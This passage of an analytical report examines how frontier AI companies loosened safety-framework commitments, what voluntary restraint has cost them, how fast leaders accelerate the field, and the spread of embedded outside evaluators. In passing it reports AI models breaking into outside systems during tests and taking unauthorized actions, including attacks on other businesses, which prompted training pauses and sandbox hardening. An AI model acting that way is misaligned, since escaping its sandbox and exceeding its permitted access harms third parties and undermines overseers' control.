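The third version, from September 2025, let Google take competitors' models into account in its deployment decisions. It also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to the passages Zhu reproduces, the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, with a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The new one covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially beyond "historical rates". Removing "can" may matter more than removing the number, because under the old wording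 Google could have identified a dangerous model by testing it. Read literally, the new threshold is met only after the acceleration has happened.

Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. Zhu also found that Google had replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and that it no longer promised to update its safety cases through red-teaming, saying only that it may update them if it thinks this necessary. These changes make the framework more flexible, but they have no obvious connection to competition. Google added a new set of tracked capability levels in April 2026.

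### Meta and xAI

In April 2026, Meta replaced the "Do not release" rule for high-risk models in its February 2025 framework with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta gave no reason in the changelog entry.

The two rules are more similar than their labels. Under the old rule, Meta would keep the model from the public and work to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new one, it may deploy the model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that level, and it needs strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. The new rule is clearer about what Meta must prove, but Meta also explicitly allowed itself to release a model in a case where its headline promise had been to refuse.

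Meta had made a less visible change in March 2025, when it replaced the framework on its website with an altered text under the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the best existing ones. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only matched them. For a company trying to catch up with the leaders, this could exclude most of the models it builds. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, and only Meta's had material changes.

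xAI has not explained any of its four revisions, including those that dropped the commitment to outside testing of its safeguards in August 2025 and the numerical limit on lying in June 2026. It replaced the limit with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it identified. "Systemic risk" is the term used in European AI law, and xAI had released the previous version two days before California's law took effect. Legal compliance is therefore a plausible motive for some of the changes, but xAI has not confirmed it.

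xAI's founder has used something like the frontier argument to justify the company's existence. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause less than four months earlier. Musk was defending his entry into the race, not the later changes to xAI's framework, so nobody should count those changes as further uses of the argument.

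### Similar reasons from different companies

Competition appears in several of these cases, but the companies drew different conclusions from it:

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (2026) | If it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace | Frontier argument |
| OpenAI removes the cap on returns (2025) | It needs more capital to pursue its mission | Frontier argument about money |
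| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge (2025) | Democracies should lead in AI | Frontier argument about countries |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals (2025) | A rival's careless release would limit what its own safeguards achieve | Marginal risk |
| Meta allows high-risk models with safeguards (2026) | None in the changelog entry | None |
| xAI revises its framework (2025 and 2026) | None | None |

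A company that relies on marginal risk must show that its safeguards no longer prevent much harm. A company that relies on the frontier argument can admit that its safeguards still work, but must then show that its place at the frontier prevents more harm than they do. Evidence that a rival has released an unprotected model supports the first claim but barely supports the second.

Musk's statement is the most useful for judging motives, because xAI later failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index, on which Anthropic received the highest grade. If the founders of both companies say they must build AI because others will build it anyway, an observer can infer very little from that argument about how careful a company will be. The same applies to OpenAI's appeal to its mission and Google's appeal to democracy.

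The frontier argument can be sound even when a careless company makes it, because that does not change the facts about a careful company's rivals, its influence or how much its promises hold it back. The companies' claims also conflict less than they seem to. They cannot all be the most careful developer, but the argument requires only that a company be more careful than whoever would take its place. Several companies could meet that condition at once, though the least careful could not.

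Widespread use of the argument does affect the balance of gains and harms if companies copy one another's relaxations. The order of events is consistent with copying. Anthropic broadened its exception for cases where rivals are reckless in October 2024, Google made some protections depend on the rest of the industry in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. But none of them cited another's exception as a reason for its own change, and all three faced the same competition, so they may have reached similar terms independently.

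A fair comparison also doesn't reward companies for staying silent. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment, whereas xAI explained nothing. Readers who judge companies by the faults in their explanations will be hardest on those that explain themselves. The same questions about need and influence apply to a company that says nothing, but it leaves readers no evidence to answer them.

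OpenAI's restructuring is the only decision by one of Anthropic's competitors for which there is prior evidence that keeping the commitment would have been very costly. OpenAI has not announced any use of its clause about rivals, so the clause cannot yet have kept the company at the frontier. Google had stayed at the frontier while its pledge was in force. None of the four companies has identified a specific improvement in another developer's safety practices that it could bring about only by relaxing its own commitment.

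## What restraint has cost, and how much leaders speed up the field

Developers have sometimes voluntarily held back a model or stopped training. What happened to them afterwards is evidence about the frontier argument's third premise, that a company would lose its place at the frontier by keeping a commitment. Few of them were carrying out a written promise at the time, so their experience shows what a developer loses by delaying, whatever the reason.

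### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In its 2023 statement on why it builds frontier models, the company said it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and had begun offering it to customers only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Claude went on sale the following March.

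By delaying, Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, though a chatbot from Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, might have attracted far fewer. Anthropic still became one of the leading developers. It had hardly any revenue to lose in 2022, and investors were willing to fund it without a product.

The episode supports a limited form of the first premise, that others will build the technology anyway. Anthropic's restraint postponed the public race by eight months at most, because a rival then started it. Those months may also have been worth less than the same delay today. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, whereas researchers can learn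 a great deal from current models.

### Four months without a general release of Mythos

Anthropic had more to lose from holding back models in 2026. By February it had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it offered Mythos Preview to a select group of companies as part of a cybersecurity programme, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Everyone else could buy Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic acknowledged was "less broadly capable", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic did not put a Mythos-class model on general release until June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that block answers in some high-risk areas.

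Amodei says Anthropic lost a significant part of its lead of several months because of the delay. Anthropic has not published the comparison behind this estimate, and outsiders could not test its models against rivals' unreleased ones. But the loss is plausible, because Anthropic kept its best product from most customers for four months.

Despite the loss, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, according to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It might have grown faster still if Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale.

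Anthropic also gave up less than it would have in a four-month halt, because withholding a finished model costs a company sales but doesn't stop its research. Anthropic could keep training successors and using Mythos in its own research, and by August it had an internal model that appeared to be stronger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release this model but was not slowing development broadly.

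### Biology filters and the Pentagon

Other restraints cost a little every day. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content, to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that these classifiers made up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He worried that companies could save money by dropping theirs. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year grows 5 percent in about eight days.

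Filters also annoy customers who have legitimate questions. After Anthropic released Fable 5, developers and researchers complained that the company was secretly switching them to a weaker model for certain types of request. Anthropic then changed how it tells users about the restrictions, according to *AI safety controls become transparent*. Neither the expense nor the complaints came close to pushing Anthropic out of the leading group, which fits its description of its ASL-3 safeguards as affordable.

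The dispute with the Pentagon carried a larger risk. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). That label threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors as well as to the military.

Dubach reports that a federal court issued an injunction in March, and puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion. By June it was about $965 billion, so the dispute evidently did not scare investors away. But the injunction limited the damage. The case shows that a company can survive a confrontation with its government when a court protects it, but not what it would lose if the government carried out all its threats.

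### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into outside systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, while OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks.

Anthropic used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where models are trained and tested. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

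The two companies paused at about the same time, so neither gained much on the other. Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Both also had a strong commercial reason to regain control of models that had attacked other businesses. Their pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would lose by pausing alone over a danger its rivals did not recognise.

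Anthropic held back further in the autumn. Amodei described the measures in his essay of 30 November, and they differ in what they stop and when they end:

| What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers meet the standard it thinks more capable models require, with no date |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress |
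| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research on stronger ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The pause in releases has no fixed length, and it had begun before Amodei announced it. Some press reports treated the two as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the condition for ending the release pause but describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release. Customers could keep using the models already on sale.

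Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, in addition to dozens of technical staff it had already moved.

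Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but the rise is a poor measure of what investors think of safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours over the preceding weekend, which the company had not confirmed, that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Delaying a model because it is too capable for the available safeguards also tells investors that the model is very capable.

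It is too early to say how much these measures will hurt Anthropic. If OpenAI or Google releases a much stronger model before Anthropic resumes, the delay will look like a serious setback.

### Earlier delays at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing the model and improving its behaviour before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4 was still the strongest public model when it came out, either because OpenAI's lead was longer than seven months or because its rivals had not yet started to hurry.

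Google had a harder time. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but allowed the public only limited tests. After ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told employees that wrong answers from a chatbot would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and spent much of the next two years trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Google eventually caught up, and Gemini is now among the three strongest families of models. Google had income from search advertising, its own chips and one of the world's largest groups of AI researchers. A start-up that fell as far behind might have run out of money before it recovered. Google's recovery is therefore evidence that a company can return to the frontier after leaving it, but mainly for companies as rich as Google.

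By early September, Google had not announced a training pause like those of summer 2026. At that time, Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to reveal one.

### Why surviving a short delay proves little about a long one

Anthropic ended 2026 in a stronger position than ever. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it tested in November. Anthropic's stock market listing that month raised $81 billion, the most on record. OpenAI, which had delayed Astra, had the second-ranked model. These results contradict the claim that any delay a company makes on its own is ruinous.

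These cases are much weaker evidence about a pause that lasts a year or stops all training. Companies choose when to hold back, and they can choose times when doing so will barely reduce their lead. Suppose a company accepts only delays that it expects to shorten its lead by less than two months. It will keep its place after nearly all of them, but its record won't show what happens when a delay shortens the lead by six months. Outsiders would learn more from a company that held back even though it expected to lose its place. None of these companies has described its own delay that way.

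A company also risks less with a voluntary pause than with a binding promise of the same length. Anthropic can resume training in January if OpenAI pulls ahead, so it risks at most the ground it loses before it changes course. A strict pause commitment would make it wait until the safeguards were ready. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability makes a pause useful to rivals and governments, but it also exposes the company to losing more ground.

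Anthropic's success also doesn't show that its restraint cost it nothing. Its sales may have grown because customers wanted AI for programming, and they might have grown more if the company had released Mythos in February. The episodes show that the company could bear the costs, but not how large they were.

### How close the race is

How long a company can pause depends on how far behind its rivals are, which varies by rival. ABC News reported that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are within a few months of one another and usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Artificial Analysis ranks models by their test scores, but a gap in scores does not translate directly into a lead in months.

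A leader's rivals also include developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that these models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Comparisons of public models can understate a leader's advantage because companies have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic had Mythos-class models four months before the public could use one. If a leader typically holds its best model back for that long, a public gap of three months means a real gap of about seven months.

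Cybersecurity offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos at hacking by October. That was about eight months after Anthropic had the first such models and six months after it showed Mythos Preview to selected companies. The six-month gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

These gaps also limit what a delay can achieve. While Anthropic withheld Mythos, defenders had time to repair software before most attackers could use anything like it. Once someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and no effective safeguards, withholding Mythos protects almost nobody. If the gap in hacking ability is six or seven months, a four-month delay can give defenders most of its benefit before such a model appears, but a two-year delay by one company cannot.

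### How long a leader could pause

A company's lead over its strongest rival helps set a rough limit on how long it can pause and stay at the frontier. Let L be that lead in months, and let B be the number of months the company could fall behind and still count as part of the frontier. If its progress stops completely while the rival continues at its usual speed, it can pause for up to L + B months. If some research continues and only a share s of its progress stops, the limit is (L + B)/s months.

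With B set at two months, the limits are:

| Company's position before the pause | All progress stops | Half its progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| Three months ahead | 5 months | 10 months |
| One month ahead | 3 months | 6 months |
| One month behind | 1 month | 2 months |

By this estimate, a company can tolerate a six-week delay unless it is already a month behind and the delay stops all its progress. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of one model while its researchers kept working, so its progress did not stop completely. If the delay halved its progress, it would shorten Anthropic's lead by about three weeks.

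Once AI does much of the research, the formula probably overstates how long a company can wait. A rival that keeps training gets a better research assistant sooner and can use it to widen the gap. Customers and staff may also leave before the company drops out of the leading group. On the other hand, rivals may slow down if they no longer have a leader to catch up with.

Even on generous assumptions, no company could pause for years and keep its lead. Karnofsky feared that the security requirements in Anthropic's old policy could have forced a pause that long. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but no company has a long enough lead to gain that time alone. So he wants companies to slow down together, which he says would give them the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The third premise is therefore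 convincing for a pause of a year or more, but not for one of a few weeks. Anyone defending a particular relaxation has to say whether the old commitment was about to require a long pause or a short one.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

Anthropic delays some models but builds others very quickly. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

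The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress was nearer 1.3 or 3.

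METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else, such as more computing power and staff, would account for about 0.2.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic has sped up more than the rest of the field, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

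The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise progress at the old rate. The faster trend appears once unreleased models are included. A rival that looks only at public releases will therefore underestimate the leader's pace, and a pause in releases can make the leader look slower than it is.

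In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic announced four days later that it had met the threshold. Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The projection rests on a short and noisy trend, but it explains why critics worry about a company that doubles its speed while calling for the field to slow down.

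Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company has commercial reasons to guard its methods, but this explanation also implies that Anthropic thinks its methods would help rivals move faster. Such secrecy limits how much a leader speeds up the field, but it also makes the leader's own acceleration harder for outsiders to judge.

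### How a leader's progress reaches its rivals

The source of progress matters because rivals can copy better algorithms more easily than they can acquire large numbers of chips. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

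If Kaplan is right, a leader can speed up its rivals without selling them anything. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, researchers publish papers, and developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers. Even just learning that a method works saves rivals months of trying alternatives.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed to match a given level of capability by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study, which focused on pretraining, found a factor of about 3 per year from 2012 to 2023. At the newer rates, the computing power a follower needs to match today's leader falls by about 27 to 38 percent in six weeks and by at least half in three months.

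The higher estimate depends on fitting a trend line to the most efficient models, and it does not separate what followers invented from what they learned from leaders. It still suggests why restraint on the size of training runs would not hold rivals back for long. It also gives a leader a reason to keep a dangerous model private, because rivals could not then train on its answers.

Companies have begun to share measurements that might help them slow down together. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but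 warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

### What can be attributed to one company

Critics say Anthropic's contribution to the AI race began before the company was founded. Several of its founders and early leaders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which led much of the industry to build larger systems. Some critics think no later safety advance has made up for the resulting acceleration. More recently, several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

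Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to join two races by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that the company could set an example from second place.

These claims mix effects that are easy and hard to attribute. A company is plainly responsible for the models it builds. If it is two months ahead of everyone else, then without it, its most advanced capabilities would arrive about two months later, even if its competitors kept the same pace. This direct effect is therefore small in a close race, which supports the premise that others would build the technology anyway.

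The indirect effect could be larger. Suppose that copying the leader and trying to beat it have made its rivals 10 percent faster for two years. Without the leader, they would need 28.6 months to make the progress that now takes them 26, so the same abilities would arrive about 4.6 months later than they did, instead of two months later. The 10 percent is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. It can't be inferred from METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its own pace, since a company can speed up without making its rivals faster.

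The release of ChatGPT is one fairly clear case of a release that accelerated rivals. Google had held back its own chatbot, then rushed out Bard within four months. OpenAI may itself have been responding to pressure. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. If so, Anthropic may have added to the pressure simply by being one of those rivals, even though it was holding Claude back.

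Leading companies can also speed up the field through their revenue, which pays for more computing power. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. He attributes the rise to Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's commercial success has therefore probably increased the resources going into frontier AI, but some of its customers would otherwise have bought a rival's model, and their spending adds nothing to the total.

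An estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up the field would have to subtract the effect of its restraint. During the months it withheld Claude and Mythos, competitors had less to copy and less to respond to. But a leader that influences a rival's safety practices will usually influence its capabilities too, because both kinds of influence come through the recruits both companies want, the techniques they publish and the customers they compete for. If, as a defender might argue, Anthropic's influence is strong, the 10 percent in the example may be too low. If it is weak, the company has done little to speed up its rivals but has also had little chance to make them safer.

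## Influence on other AI companies

Anthropic says that its example led rivals to adopt safety frameworks and filters against biological misuse, and observers say the same of embedded evaluators. These practices count as evidence of Anthropic's influence only if its example caused rivals to adopt them. Timing also matters to the argument that staying at the frontier justifies relaxing safety commitments. Frameworks and filters spread while Anthropic's pause commitment was still in force, so their spread cannot be a gain from dropping it.

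### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI announced a month later that it was writing one and published it that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took until February 2025. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Anthropic now makes that claim only for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it is accurate only for OpenAI.

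METR and a series of government summits also encouraged companies to write such policies. METR introduced the concept in 2023 and published its proposal in the same month as Anthropic's policy. The British government asked leading companies to describe how they would handle increasingly capable models before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI announced its plan less than a week before the summit opened. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to write one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the cluster of new frameworks that month much better than Anthropic's policy, which was 17 months old.

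The texts don't settle whether Anthropic's policy led other companies to adopt similar ones. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, suggests that some of the similarity may have developed in parallel at large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure. Companies that worked from METR's proposal would also have ended up with capability thresholds, tests and matching safeguards, even if they had not read Anthropic's version. Williams and Freund, however, think that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The most specific evidence is a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework that acknowledges a parallel with Anthropic's policy.

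Anthropic probably sped up the adoption of safety frameworks. METR could write a template, but only a developer could show that a company could publish a framework and still attract customers and investors. The size of the effect is less certain. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until the Seoul summit to publish its framework, Anthropic's example brought publication forward by about five months.

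The pause commitment also spread, at least on paper, since most of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025 included conditions for halting work. But if Anthropic deserves credit for these conditions, it is because it made a strict promise.

### Filters against biological misuse

Anthropic says that "some companies" have put in place classifiers similar to its own, but it doesn't name them or give dates. Anthropic published research on its classifiers in early 2025 and began using them under its ASL-3 standard in May. By then, OpenAI was already running a monitor for biological and chemical threats on o3 and o4-mini, which it released in April. OpenAI therefore can't have copied the monitor from Anthropic's ASL-3 launch, though it could have learned from the earlier research. In July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability and added further protections.

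The two systems have the same basic design. Anthropic's classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and OpenAI's monitor is also a separate model that can block dangerous content. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because adding a second model is an obvious way to catch what the first one lets through.

The companies also had a common reason to act, since several could no longer rule out that their models would help novices build weapons. Anthropic may have influenced them indirectly. If its example helped persuade OpenAI to write a framework, and that framework later led OpenAI to add filters, Anthropic deserves some credit for the filters.

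Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard, and lists this among the successes of the old policy. This account complicates the frontier argument, because it means a binding commitment led to the safeguard that Anthropic now says others have imitated.

### Embedded evaluators

The evidence of influence is much better for embedded evaluators. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI on 12 September 2026. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's.

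OpenAI had supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but promising access like an employee's went much further. OpenAI is very unlikely to have made the same promise on the same day for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI had other reasons to promise something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pledge came after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, when public worry about catastrophic risk was high. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in August, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These pressures help explain why OpenAI was ready to act when it did, but not why it chose Anthropic's terms. Anthropic therefore probably affected what OpenAI promised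 more than whether it promised anything.

#### What each company delivered

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive the promised access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff had been working at the company since 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

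OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
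|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
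| Other limits on publishing | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it | What employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

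METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Transluce does, but its scope is narrow. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for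 such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also acknowledged the lack of standards.

Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks companies to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which OpenAI can do without giving anyone employee-level access. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but two months later it had delivered something closer to the accord's weaker standard.

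#### How much the evaluators can tell the public

Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December to defend the company's heavy redactions to METR's report on its acceleration. White (2026) declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

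*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR could not be a real check in any case. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Despite its ties to AI companies, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed a warning threshold. But METR can only report a danger, and neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a model.

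So far, Anthropic's example has only led one rival, OpenAI, to give outsiders wider access. OpenAI's assessors have barely started work, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic's example has made OpenAI's models any safer.

#### Whether this influence depended on relaxing the pause commitment

Anthropic made its pledge about seven months after dropping the pause commitment, so this example could count as a gain from the trade. It counts only if Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier by September had it kept the commitment. The public evidence suggests it would have kept its place, because Anthropic did not announce until November that it had met the threshold most likely to have forced a pause under the old policy.

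Unpublished tests of Anthropic's Mythos models could show that the old policy would have required a pause sooner. If they don't, Anthropic could have made the same pledge from the same position while keeping its pause commitment.

### Whether rivals copied the weaker commitments

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own, particularly on pausing deployment. Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models two months later, and xAI revised its framework in June. Neither company gave a reason, so their statements don't show whether Anthropic's example influenced them.

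The timing suggests influence, but only weakly. Companies revise their frameworks often and, as Zhu found, usually loosen the commitments they change. Another company would probably have loosened a commitment that spring even if Anthropic had changed nothing. Google DeepMind also revised its framework in April, but strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

OpenAI had not followed Anthropic by September. Its 2025 framework, which requires it to halt development at the Critical threshold, was still the latest version in Zhu's collection that month. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, and whether it keeps that requirement will be a better test of imitation than anything so far.

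The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or voided their pause pledges. Version 3.0 does not fully explain this finding, because OpenAI and Google had both made some of their protections depend on competitors about a year before Anthropic dropped its commitment.

It is not yet known whether any company has dropped a pause commitment since February and publicly cited Anthropic. A missing citation would be weak evidence against influence, because a company that copies a rival's retreat has little reason to admit it. An investigator could look instead for board papers or drafts that discuss Anthropic's change. Competitors could also have learned from the change that a company can survive dropping a well-known promise, but this might not affect their written policies until one of their own promises becomes burdensome.

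### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Williams and Freund also hoped that rivals would adopt the two documents Anthropic introduced in exchange. When they wrote, no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a format as structured as a Risk Report.

OpenAI has since moved in that direction by writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says its embedded assessments will complement them. Its use of safety cases is not good evidence that it copied Anthropic. Although a safety case, like a Risk Report, must justify going ahead, engineers in other industries wrote safety cases long before Anthropic existed, and Google DeepMind's framework already provided for them in 2025.

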